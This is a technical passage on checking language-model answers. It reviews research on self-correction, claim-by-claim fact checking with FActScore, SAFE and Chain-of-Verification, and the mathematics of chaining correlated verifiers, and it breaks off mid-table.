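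A system that picks the highest-scoring sample always returns an answer, even if every sample is bad. If a wrong answer is worse than no answer, it makes sense to also set a minimum score and return the highest-scoring sample only if its score exceeds that minimum.

### Asking a model to check its own answer

Early attempts at self-checking often made answers worse. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a three-prompt procedure in which the model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then answered again using the review. The table shows accuracy in percent.

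| | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| Llama-2-70B, school mathematics | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

The reviews corrected some errors, but the models more often replaced right answers with wrong ones. GPT-3.5 did especially badly on the multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in these questions often seem relevant, so asking the model to reconsider pushes it towards one of them.

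The risk is greatest when the first answer is usually right. GPT-4 could have gained at most 4.5 points in mathematics by correcting every error, but abandoning one correct answer in twenty would have lowered its score by almost 5. Rewording the request for a review did not raise accuracy above that of the first answer. With three different versions of the request, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy in mathematics after two reviews was 90% or 91%, compared with 91.5% for the first answer. The test had only 200 questions, so these small differences could be due to chance, but they provide no evidence of a benefit.

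Huang and colleagues found that some earlier studies reporting large gains from self-correction had used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model never revised a correct answer. With the key, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5% in mathematics and GPT-3.5's to 89.7% on everyday knowledge. In another study, on a constrained writing task, the review prompt included instructions that the first prompt had left out. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8% and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

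These experiments used models from 2023, and they don't show whether the models lacked the knowledge to find their errors or had it but failed to use it. In the single-author preprint *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tried to separate these explanations by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Tsui then measured how often the model still reached the correct final answer.

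For 14 openly available models without built-in reasoning, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error appeared in the model's own answer than when it appeared in a user's message. A model that recovered from 60% of errors in users' messages would therefore recover from about 21% of the same errors in its own text. The models often had the necessary knowledge but did not use it on their own answers.

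The 64.5% applies to errors the experimenter planted, and Tsui cautions that it does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in normal use. Tsui also collected errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. The same models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these errors when they saw them in a user's message. So presenting an answer as someone else's work should help a little, but a model will probably still miss most of its own mistakes.

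Post-training probably causes the drop. Typical answers in ordinary training sets contain no words such as "wait" or "however", which often introduce a correction, while examples of long reasoning contain dozens. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, the drop shrank by 76%. Models trained to reason at length showed little or no drop. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the drop by 89% in the non-reasoning models.

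That last improvement was measured only on answers that contained an error, so the test didn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer, which was the main problem in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. A developer who wants to try "Wait" should also test it on correct answers.

### Training a model to check itself

Training can make self-checking more reliable. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained small models to check their answers to trivia questions in five steps:

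1. Answer the question.
2. Write a related question that tests the answer, for example by rephrasing the original.
3. Answer the related question.
4. Answer the original question again in light of that.
5. Judge whether the two answers to the original question agree, and withhold the answer if they don't.

The training examples had to include wrong answers so that the models could learn to reject them. To avoid teaching the models those falsehoods, the researchers left the wrong answers visible in the examples but did not train the models to reproduce them. They compared the result with a simpler method that needs no training. It draws several samples and withholds the answer if they disagree.

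| Correct / wrong / withheld | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0% / 22.0% / 0.9% | 79.9% / 14.8% / 5.3% |
| Withholding when samples disagree | 74.0% / 11.3% / 14.6% | 58.4% / 2.1% / 39.5% |
| Trained to check itself | 74.3% / 9.7% / 16.0% | 75.0% / 10.1% / 15.0% |

For Gemma-2-9B, training raised the odds that a returned answer was correct from 3.5 to 7.7, equivalent to adding a verifier with a Λ of about 2.2. Withholding on disagreement did almost as well, with an equivalent Λ of 1.9. For Llama-3.1-8B, withholding on disagreement removed far more errors than training but also lost many more correct answers, so the better method depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. The trained model has the practical advantage of writing out the whole check in one response, without extra samples.

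Across the eight models in the study, this form of training removed 32% to 70% of wrong answers, along with 1 to 6 percentage points of correct ones. It worked less well on questions from other sources. On HotpotQA, the share of Gemma-2-9B's returned answers that were correct rose only from 44% to 56%. The training examples also had to come from a closely related model. Gemma-2-9B withheld only 1.5% of its answers after training on examples from a Qwen model, probably because the two models have learned different facts.

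In mathematics, a model can often find an error by reworking a step, without any new facts. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three Qwen2.5 models only to judge whether their own solutions were correct. A program compared each solution with the known answer, and the researchers balanced the training data so that half the solutions were wrong. They trained other copies of the same models only to solve problems. The table shows how accurately each version judged solutions from a different model.

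| | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training a model to solve problems did not reliably make it a better checker. Training it to check gave the smallest model a large advantage, but the largest model gained less than one point. Even the best of these checkers was fairly weak, with an accuracy of 69.5%. That would correspond to a Λ of about 2.3 if the checker were equally accurate on right and wrong solutions.

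Learning to check also helped the models solve problems. On average over six mathematics tests, the 7B model scored 38.4% after training to check and 38.9% after training to solve. Its solutions were only about a quarter as long after training to check, which leaves more of a fixed compute budget for extra samples. The two smaller models scored slightly higher after training to check than after training to solve.

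The researchers also used the smallest model's verdicts on its own solutions to adjust a majority vote. After the model was trained to check solutions, this adjustment raised accuracy by 1.2 points on MATH-500 and 1.4 points on a set of olympiad problems, and left it unchanged on a third test. Before that training, the same adjustment lowered accuracy on the third test by 3.6 points. A developer should confirm that a model's verdicts on its own answers are informative before using them to adjust a vote.

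### Why factual questions need outside evidence

A method that exposes errors in mathematics may not work for facts. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model's written explanation helps a reader judge whether its answer is correct. They rewrote only the explanations, so their results concern how easily readers can detect errors, not how many errors the model makes. The readers were three other language models, scored on their average accuracy, with equal weight for right and wrong answers and for cases that were easy or hard to judge without an explanation. Random guessing would score 0.5.

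One method compared an explanation with alternative samples from the same model and rewrote it to point out any disagreements. On both mathematics tests, this raised all three models' scores, by 0.024 to 0.083. On factual questions, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.069 to a gain of 0.036. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a reader can check a calculation for inconsistencies, but that checking a factual claim requires further information, which another sample from the same model often can't provide.

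The factual explanations were then split into single claims, which a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged correct, incorrect or impossible to verify. When the rewritten explanation flagged the doubtful claims, the score rose for all three models on both factual tests, by 0.026 to 0.086.

The gains are modest, and a human reader might respond differently. The researchers compared their model readers with 19 students, but only on 40 mathematics answers, where the students were right 83.6% of the time without an explanation and 80.9% with one. The fact checker was also a language model. It could help because it had learned facts that the smaller models had not, but it would probably miss errors about facts that it had not learned either. Catching those errors requires a source outside any model's memory.

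## Checking a long answer claim by claim

A system can check each claim in a long answer separately and change only the ones that fail. If a report makes 40 claims and four are false, rejecting the whole report discards 36 true claims, and accepting it leaves four errors in. Even a sentence can be too large a unit to check. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information.

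### The procedure

*DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) uses a biography of the actor Liam Neeson as an example. One sentence says that he became known in the mid-1990s for starring in *Schindler's List*, which Steven Spielberg directed. A system would check this sentence in five steps.

1. Split the text into claims. This sentence gives "He gained recognition in the mid-1990s", "Steven Spielberg directed *Schindler's List*" and a few others. A language model usually does the splitting. The prompt in *FactReasoner* (2025) forbids it to add information or correct mistakes. If the model corrected an error while splitting, the claim would pass the check and the error would stay in the answer.
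2. Restore the context that each claim lost. "He" becomes "Liam Neeson", or "Liam Neeson, the actor from Northern Ireland" if the name alone is ambiguous.
3. Find evidence for each claim, in a given document, a database or the results of a web search.
4. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
5. Delete, correct or mark each claim that fails.

Deleting a claim that fails the check is the simplest repair, but later sentences may depend on it. If a biography wrongly says that a scientist won a prize, a sentence about how she spent the prize money has to go too. A correction keeps the subject covered but may contain new errors, so the system should check it as well. Marking a claim as unconfirmed lets the reader decide whether to trust it, which makes sense when the evidence is missing.

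### What a check gains and loses

Suppose an answer has 40 claims, of which 4 are false. The check rejects 3 of the false claims and 2 true ones, and the system deletes all 5.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 36 | 34 |
| False claims | 4 | 1 |
| Precision (share of claims that are true) | 90% | 97.1% |

The check accepts 34 of 36 true claims (β = 0.94) and 1 of 4 false ones (α = 0.25), so Λ = β/α is about 3.8. The odds that a claim is true rise from 9:1 before the check to 34:1 among accepted claims, but the check also rejects two true claims.

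Checking each claim helps less when a reader needs an answer with no errors. If the check has a 75% chance of catching each false claim, independently of the others, it removes every error from only 32% of answers that contain four false claims.

The developer should report precision together with the number of true claims the check removes, just as she reports an error rate together with the answer rate. Correcting false claims instead of removing them avoids some of this loss. If the system replaced the three false claims it caught with true ones, the answer would have 37 true claims out of 38.

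### Chain-of-Verification

Chain-of-Verification is a way for a model to check its own long answers. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the facts in it.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It compares the answers with the draft and writes a revised version.

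In one example, the user asks for politicians born in New York, and the draft includes Hillary Clinton. The model then generates a question about her birthplace, answers it with Chicago, and leaves her out of the revised list.

Checking claims one at a time can work because a model may answer a short question correctly after getting the same fact wrong in a longer text. When Llama 65B listed people of a given profession born in a given city, only about 17% of the names were right, but it answered about 70% of the questions correctly when asked about each person separately.

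The benefit depends partly on hiding the draft during the third step. If the prompt contains a false statement, the model is likely to repeat it. Tsui's finding that models often overlook errors in their own text points the same way. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared four versions:

- In the joint version, one prompt produces both the questions and the answers, with the draft in view.
- In the two-step version, a second prompt contains the questions but not the draft.
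- In the factored version, each question has its own prompt, so the answers can't influence one another either.
- "Factor+revise" adds a separate prompt for each question that compares its answer with the draft. The final revision uses these comparisons.

They tested three of these on biographies and scored the results with an automatic version of FActScore. Multiplying the average score by the average number of facts gives a rough count of supported facts per biography, and the remaining facts are unsupported.

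| | FActScore | Facts | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor+revise | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The full procedure removed about half of the unsupported facts and few of the supported ones. Hiding the draft helped, but comparing each answer explicitly with the draft helped more.

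The loss of correct answers was greater for the lists of people. The two-step version raised precision from 17% to 36% and cut the number of wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. Dhuliawala and colleagues call this a relatively small reduction, though it is more than a third.

The wording of the questions also affects precision. On a harder set of lists, the factored version reached a precision of 22% with open questions such as "Where was she born?" and 19% with yes-or-no questions. The researchers noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact a yes-or-no question contained.

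Llama 65B is a base model from 2023, so these figures are out of date, but the method's main weakness does not depend on the model's age. In these experiments the model answered every question from memory, so an error that it repeats each time will pass the check. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises this objection for specialised fields such as engineering. In the biography test, PerplexityAI, which used web search, did better than Chain-of-Verification on very rare facts. A developer can keep the four steps and add a search to the third.

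### FActScore

FActScore uses claim checking to measure how accurate a model's long texts are. For one text,

score = number of claims the source supports / number of claims in the text

The model's score is the average score of the texts it writes, leaving out the questions it declines. Min and colleagues assume that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these roughly meet the assumptions. Medical advice would not meet the second, since a wrong dose matters more than a wrong publication date.

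In the original study, freelancers checked biographies of 183 people for about $4 per text. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. All three systems made more errors later in the text, perhaps because early mistakes led to further ones.

Min and colleagues built an automatic version to avoid the cost of human checking. A language model splits the text into claims, a search retrieves passages from Wikipedia, and another model judges each claim. With the best judging model for each system, the automatic score came within 2 percentage points of the human one.

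That figure is about the average score, in which wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can cancel out. Accepting or rejecting each claim by coin toss would give InstructGPT a score of 50%, 7.5 points from the true score, but would be useless for deciding which claims to delete. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT was the better judge of single claims but often gave a less accurate average, because most of its mistakes were wrong acceptances. A developer who wants to repair text should therefore measure α and β on single claims.

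FActScore also does not measure what a text leaves out. One biography of Mary I of England had high precision but did not explain how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. A model can raise its score by writing less, which becomes a problem if developers train it to maximize the score.

### SAFE and its successors

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, extends claim checking beyond biographies by using web search. It splits the answer into claims, rewrites vague references and removes claims it classifies as irrelevant to the question. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports that SAFE then runs up to five rounds of Google searches for each remaining claim and uses a language model to judge the results. An answer with 40 claims could therefore need 200 searches.

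*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) cites an argument by Song and colleagues that the relevance filter also removes many claims that SAFE could have checked. A false claim that the filter removes is never checked, so it stays in the answer.

Song and colleagues' own method, VeriScore, extracts only claims that a search could confirm or refute, so it skips opinions and advice. Later methods mostly try to reduce the cost or improve the evidence. FaStFact, as *ElementCheck* (2026) describes it, extracts claims from larger pieces of text and skips the search when the model's confidence in a claim is high enough. It also uses longer passages from the documents it finds instead of short snippets. Skipping searches saves money, but false claims with high model confidence may go unchecked.

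VeriFact adds a list of facts that a good answer should contain, so it can also measure omissions. *EAVer* (2026) replaces the separate stages with one trained agent that checks a whole response. The agent groups related claims and reuses evidence, so checking five claims about the same person need not take five searches. HalluHard's judge has a narrower task than these methods, which is to check whether the source the model cited supports the claim.

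### How splitting goes wrong

All these methods depend on the first two steps, and choices made there can affect the result as much as the text itself does. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze checked the same biographies, from 12 language models, in several ways. The average score was 33.0% when the judge saw small claims without context, and 61.5% when the researchers restored each sentence's context before splitting it and also showed that context to the judge. Removing repeated claims lowered the higher score only to 59.2%. Nobody had labelled these biographies by hand, so the experiment doesn't show which score is closest to the truth.

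Some claims are too short to check on their own. "He was a director" can't be checked until the system knows who "he" is. But restoring too much context changes the claim. In an example from Wanner and colleagues, a text wrongly calls Quentin Tarantino one of the most influential directors of 1930s cinema. The small claim that he was a director is true, but restoring its context turned it into the false claim that he was an influential 1930s director. Wanner and colleagues therefore give the judge both versions and ask only about the small one.

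Splitting can also remove qualifiers. *CREDENCE* (2026) warns that splitting too finely weakens words that express uncertainty or name a source. Suppose an answer says that, according to one small trial, a drug may reduce migraines. If the claim becomes "The drug reduces migraines", a judge may find a review that calls the evidence inconclusive and reject a statement that was true. The opposite error happens when "the first company to sell the device in Europe" becomes "The company sold the device in Europe". The judge accepts the shorter claim without checking whether the company was first.

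A method that splits an answer into claims may invent some claims or leave others out. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) tested one method, based on grammatical analysis, that turned "civil rights" into the claim "Rights are civil". The original sentences supported only 86% of that method's claims. The paper's own method, which gives a language model carefully split examples, produced 43.5 claims per biography, of which only 1.2 lacked support in the original sentence. The paper recommends deleting unsupported claims like these before looking for evidence. Claimify, the method in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), produces claims that follow from the source text 99% of the time. It also identifies sentences that remain ambiguous even in context.

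Comparing each claim with the sentence it came from does not reveal omissions. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) shows how two methods split the same passage about the Sukhoi Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, into claims. FActScore's method produced the vague claim "One factor is its performance in combat situations". VeriScore's method left out the whole sentence about what the aircraft's success would depend on.

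Finally, true claims can mislead when put together. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a man who was violent before his girlfriend left him and went out with someone else. If a retelling puts her date first, it implies that the date provoked him, even though every event in it happened. The researchers built a test from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes by having a language model retell the events in the wrong order.

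FActScore had an AUROC of 0.50 at telling accurate summaries from reordered ones, which is no better than chance. The highest score of any method tested was only 0.64, from GPT-4o-mini comparing the whole summary with the source. Zheng and colleagues' method, DoveScore, also checks the order of events and did more than 8% better than the other claim-level methods. The models were small and dated from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better at comparing whole texts. But a method that checks each claim separately can't detect events in the wrong order, however good its model is.

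### When splitting helps the verdict

Hu and colleagues tested whether splitting helps a verifier decide if a whole text is supported. WICE contains single claims from Wikipedia, and the part of FELM they used contains ChatGPT's answers to general knowledge questions. The table shows balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to supported and unsupported texts.

| Verifier and test | No splitting | FActScore's splitting | VeriScore's splitting |
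|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, WICE | 54.8% | 56.9% | 52.2% |
| MiniCheck, WICE | 80.0% | 71.1% | 74.7% |
| MiniCheck, FELM | 56.8% | 56.3% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, FELM | 65.3% | 57.9% | 67.3% |

Splitting short claims helped the weaker verifier slightly and made the stronger one worse. On the longer answers, VeriScore's method produced about five claims per answer and raised both verifiers' accuracy by about two points. FActScore's method produced nearly nine claims per answer and lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by more than seven points.

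Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Let A(k) be the verifier's accuracy on a text of complexity k, e the chance that a single search misleads it, and E the combined error from splitting and from all the searches for the separate claims. Splitting helps if

A(small claim) × (1 − E) > A(whole text) × (1 − e)

Suppose e is 5% and E is 10%. If a weak verifier is 80% accurate on whole texts and 90% accurate on small claims, checking claim by claim raises its overall accuracy from 76% to 81%. For a strong verifier, with accuracies of 92% and 95%, the same change lowers overall accuracy from about 87% to 86%.

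They also varied the length of the text and the number of claims. For a single sentence, the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found, fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine sentences, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. The best number of claims never exceeded the number of sentences.

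Many systems add to the problem by rejecting a sentence if any of its claims fails. If the judge wrongly rejects 3% of true claims, independently, a true sentence split into four claims fails 11% of the time. An invented or distorted claim also makes a true sentence fail, even if the judge is right about every claim.

Later studies also find that splitting claims helps in some cases but not others. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) finds that splitting helps only when each part gets its own matching evidence. Giving every part the same evidence did not improve results on two of its tests. *QuanTemp* (2024) reports a 31.6% improvement from splitting claims about numbers, which often combine several quantities. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy but multiplied the cost by two to four.

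Some of the accuracy lost by splitting text into claims can be recovered. Hu and colleagues asked a model to look for errors in the claims FActScore had extracted and split the text again. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on FELM then rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above its accuracy without splitting.

These experiments measure the accuracy of a single verdict on a whole text. A system that repairs answers also has to locate the error, so splitting the text into claims can be worthwhile even when it doesn't make the overall verdict more accurate. A sensible compromise is to split long answers into fairly large claims and leave short, simple sentences whole.

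### When sources are missing or disagree

A claim can be true even if a checker finds no evidence for it. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's claims that their annotators had marked as unsupported. Three of the labels were wrong, typically because the information was not on the person's own Wikipedia page. For example, the page about the newspaper *Românul* says that Zamfir Arbore worked there, but his own page does not mention it.

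A system should therefore search again with different terms, including the other names in the claim. If it still finds nothing, it can mark the claim as unconfirmed, or delete it if acting on a false version would be dangerous. *DeepFact* (2026) describes a rule for labeling whole sentences that separates contradicted claims from those that lack evidence. A sentence is contradicted if any of its claims is, inconclusive if none is contradicted but at least one lacks evidence, and supported otherwise. For its final test, *DeepFact* merges contradicted and inconclusive sentences into "unsupported". That is reasonable for a score, but a system that repairs text needs to keep the two labels separate, because only contradicted claims come with evidence for a correction.

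The developer needs to decide in advance how to handle conflicting sources. One rule might be to prefer official records to news reports and, for facts that change, recent sources to old ones. If two good sources still disagree, the answer should give both figures and their sources. Automatic judges are weak in a related case, where a claim is partly right and different sources bear on different parts of it. The best system in *QuanTemp* scored only 47 out of 100 on such claims, so a person should review the important ones.

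### Auditing fifty claims by hand

A developer can find most of these faults by randomly sampling fifty claims from her pilot and reading each alongside its original passage, the evidence and the verdict.

| Fault | What she sees | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claim too small | It makes sense only beside its neighbours | Split less finely or restore context |
| Lost qualifier | "May", "about", "first" or "according to" is missing | Keep the original wording |
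| Invented claim | The original sentence does not support it | Compare claims with their sentences and drop it |
| Omitted claim | Part of the sentence appears in no claim | Loosen the filter or split again |
| Wrong evidence | The source is about another person, place or year | Add context to the search |
| Wrong verdict | She reads the same evidence and disagrees | Change the judge or its instructions |
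| Misleading whole | All the claims are true, but the passage implies a false order or cause | Add claims about order and cause |

A reviewer has to read the whole passage, because a list of single claims doesn't show what was omitted or which claims are misleading in combination. The list isn't necessarily wrong if it divides the passage differently than the reviewer would. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences.

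A sample of fifty claims is enough to find common faults but not to measure them precisely. If five claims are faulty, the margin of error on that 10% is about 8 percentage points, and a fault that affects 5% of claims has an 8% chance of not appearing in the sample. At 90% precision, the sample will contain only about five false claims, too few to estimate α.

To see which splitting faults matter, a developer can correct the faulty claims by hand and rerun the rest of the check. *VetScore* (2026) did this for answers about veterinary medicine. Of 120 passages, 11 had faulty splits, most often because a claim slightly changed the original meaning. Correcting them changed the scores of the affected passages by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 across all 120. Better splitting would have made little difference in that system, so the developer's time would be better spent on the evidence or the judge.

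## Putting several verifiers in a row

A verifier that accepts 30% of wrong answers leaves many errors in what a system returns. The developer can add more verifiers and return an answer only if all of them accept it. If the verifiers make independent mistakes, even a short chain makes errors very rare. But real verifiers tend to accept the same wrong answers, so each one usually helps less than the one before. A long chain can also make the returned answers less accurate.

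### If the verifiers err independently

One acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by the likelihood ratio Λ, the true-accept rate β divided by the false-accept rate α. Aksu extends this rule to chains in *Odds Law*. Suppose that, once we know whether an answer is correct, one verifier's verdict tells us nothing more about another's. Then k acceptances multiply the odds by Λ k times. On a logarithmic scale, each acceptance adds log Λ:

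log(odds after k acceptances) = log(p/(1 − p)) + k × log Λ

where p is the base accuracy. In Aksu's example, p is 0.55 and each verifier accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, so Λ is 4. The error rate among returned answers falls from 45% with no verifier to 17% with one, 4.9% with two and 0.08% with five. By a conservative estimate, a majority vote would need about 1,400 samples to get below 0.1%.

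*Maestro Order* (Aksu, 2026) simulates a system that draws a new answer whenever any verifier rejects the last one. Each verifier has a Λ of 6.

| Verifiers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned answers that are correct | 55% | 88.0% | 97.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Average calls per question | 1.0 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 11.7 | 17.3 |

The number of calls grows faster than the number of verifiers because each verifier also rejects some correct answers, which the system has to replace. The call counts fit a β of about 0.85, at which only about half of the correct answers would pass all four verifiers (0.85⁴ = 0.52).

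Both works are single-author preprints, and the figures in the table come from a simulation without any language model. Aksu programmed the simulated verifiers to err independently, so the close match between the simulation and the formula shows that the program works but is not evidence that real verifiers make errors independently. Aksu describes chains of partly correlated verifiers as an open problem.

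### The errors that remain are harder to catch

The formula treats every wrong answer as equally likely to pass. But most verifiers will reject an answer with an impossible date, while a plausible date one year off may get past nearly all of them.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 wrong answers. Each verifier accepts each of 750 of them with probability 0.1 and each of the other 250, which are more subtle, with probability 0.9, so its average false-accept rate is 0.3. The table compares how many wrong answers pass the whole chain in this case and in one where every error has a 0.3 chance of passing each verifier.

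| Verifiers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every error equally likely to pass | 300 | 90 | 27 | 2 | 0 |
| Obvious and subtle errors | 300 | 210 | 183 | 148 | 87 |

The first verifier removes most of the obvious errors, so 225 of the 300 that remain are subtle. The second verifier then accepts 70% of those 300, even though it would accept only 30% of the original 1,000 errors.

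Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, develops this idea into a theory. It is also single-author work, and Han has tested it only on synthetic data. To derive the main formula, assume for now that the verifiers accept every correct answer. A wrong answer with its own false-accept rate α passes k verifiers with probability αᵏ. Let mₖ be the average of αᵏ over all the model's wrong answers, which statisticians call the k-th moment of α. A share p of all answers is correct and passes, and a share (1 − p)mₖ is wrong and passes anyway. The share of returned answers that are correct is therefore

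p / (p + (1 − p)mₖ)

If α is the same for every error, mₖ is αᵏ and the result matches Aksu's. If α varies, mₖ is larger than the kth power of the average α. In the example above, m₂ is 0.21 instead of 0.09.

Han measures the variation by ρ, the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer. If ᾱ is the average false-accept rate,

ρ = (m₂ − ᾱ²) / (ᾱ(1 − ᾱ))

To calculate results for longer chains, Han assumes that α follows a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. Then ρ equals 1/(a + b + 1), and

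mₖ = a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (a + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)

The next table uses a base accuracy of 0.5, an average α of 0.3 and a ρ of 0.3.

| Verifiers | Correct, if errors are independent | Correct, with ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

A developer who assumes independence underestimates the error rate by a factor of about 20 with five verifiers and about 3,000 with ten.

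The error rate now falls as a power of k rather than exponentially. For long chains it falls roughly as k⁻ᵇ, with b about 1.63 here, so doubling the length of a long chain cuts the errors to about a third. If the verifiers were independent, adding just one would achieve that. Reaching 99.9% accuracy would take six independent verifiers but about 65 of these correlated ones.

The exact figures depend on the beta distribution, and nobody has shown that the errors of real models follow it. Han also proves that each verifier adds less evidence than the one before whenever α varies. This result is safer to rely on because it doesn't assume any particular distribution.

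### Blind spots limit the whole chain

Some errors may fall in a blind spot and pass every time. If these make up a share w of a model's errors, mₖ never falls below w, so the chain can't multiply the odds of a correct answer by more than 1/w. With a base accuracy of 0.5 and w = 0.1, at most 91% of returned answers will be correct, however many verifiers with the same blind spot the developer adds.

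It takes many verdicts to confirm that an error always passes. Han simulated one case in which 10% of errors had an α of 1 and another in which the same 10% had an α of 0.97. In theory, a chain can approach perfect accuracy in the second case but can't exceed 91% in the first. With five verdicts per error, the two cases produced almost the same data, and Han needed about 50 to tell them apart. The distinction matters little for a chain of realistic length, since an error with an α of 0.97 has a 74% chance of passing ten verifiers.

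Combining verifiers with different blind spots can lower the minimum error rate. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) simulated four verifiers with independent blind spots and rejected an answer if any of them did. The effective blind-spot rate fell from 0.76 with one verifier to 0.40 with four. It would have fallen to about 0.24 if the verifiers had missed only errors in all four blind spots, but they also accepted some errors outside their blind spots. The four verifiers lowered the minimum error rate from 0.25 to 0.14. Checking a random 40% of items against the truth lowered it only to 0.22, because most of those items were outside the blind spot.

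### When another verifier does harm

Verifiers also reject some correct answers, and these losses add up in a long chain. Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are correct, and each verifier accepts on average 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Of the 300 wrong answers, 30 contain errors that every verifier misses, and each verifier accepts each of the other 270 with probability 0.22.

| Verifiers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
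|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers left | 630 | 567 | 510 | 413 | 244 |
| Wrong answers left | 90 | 43 | 33 | 30 | 30 |
| Share correct | 87.5% | 92.9% | 93.9% | 93.2% | 89.1% |

Three verifiers give the best result. After the third, almost all the remaining errors are in the blind spot, so another verifier removes 10% of the correct answers and almost none of the wrong ones. In general, adding a verifier improves accuracy only if it accepts a larger share of the correct answers that reach it than of the wrong ones.

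In Han's example, both correct and wrong answers vary in how easily they pass. The average β is 0.67 and the average α is 0.3, so passing the first verifier multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by a Λ of 2.2. From a base of 50%, the accuracy of the answers that pass every verifier peaks at 78.7% with five verifiers and falls to 62.3% with twenty. The formula for independent verifiers would give 98.2% with five. The five verifiers also reject about 82% of the correct answers.

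Han writes that retrying after a rejection avoids this problem, because rejecting a correct answer then only leads to another attempt. That seems wrong if each attempt is a new sample from the same distribution, since retrying doesn't change the odds that a returned answer is correct.

### What repeated calls do with real judges

The best real data here come from Iyengar's analysis of verdicts from eight judge models. A third of the wrong solutions to MATH-500 problems were accepted by at least six of the judges. If the judges had erred independently at their average rate, the share would have been about 15%. A formula that assumes independence would therefore overstate how well a chain of these judges can catch wrong solutions.

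Iyengar, however, tested a majority rule rather than a chain. He repeatedly called a judge chosen at random and accepted a solution if more than half of the calls accepted it. Extra calls can only lower β and α under the all-accept rule, but they can raise either one under a majority rule, because a majority vote amplifies whichever verdict most calls would give.

Write β₁ and α₁ for the rates with one call, and βₖ and αₖ for the rates with a majority of k. With unlimited samples for a question, the majority lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct exactly when

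αₖ/α₁ > βₖ/β₁

The majority does harm if it increases acceptances of wrong answers by a larger factor than acceptances of correct ones, so an increase in α alone doesn't make it harmful.

One of Iyengar's examples helps distinguish the two rules. The base accuracy is 0.4, and each call accepts 60% of the wrong answers with probability 0.75 and the other 40% with probability 0.05. The table adds a chain of three calls and shows the share of accepted answers that are correct, for two kinds of verdict on correct answers.

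| | One call | Majority of very many calls | All of three calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of correct answers always pass, the rest never | 56.1% | 50.0% | 70.3% |
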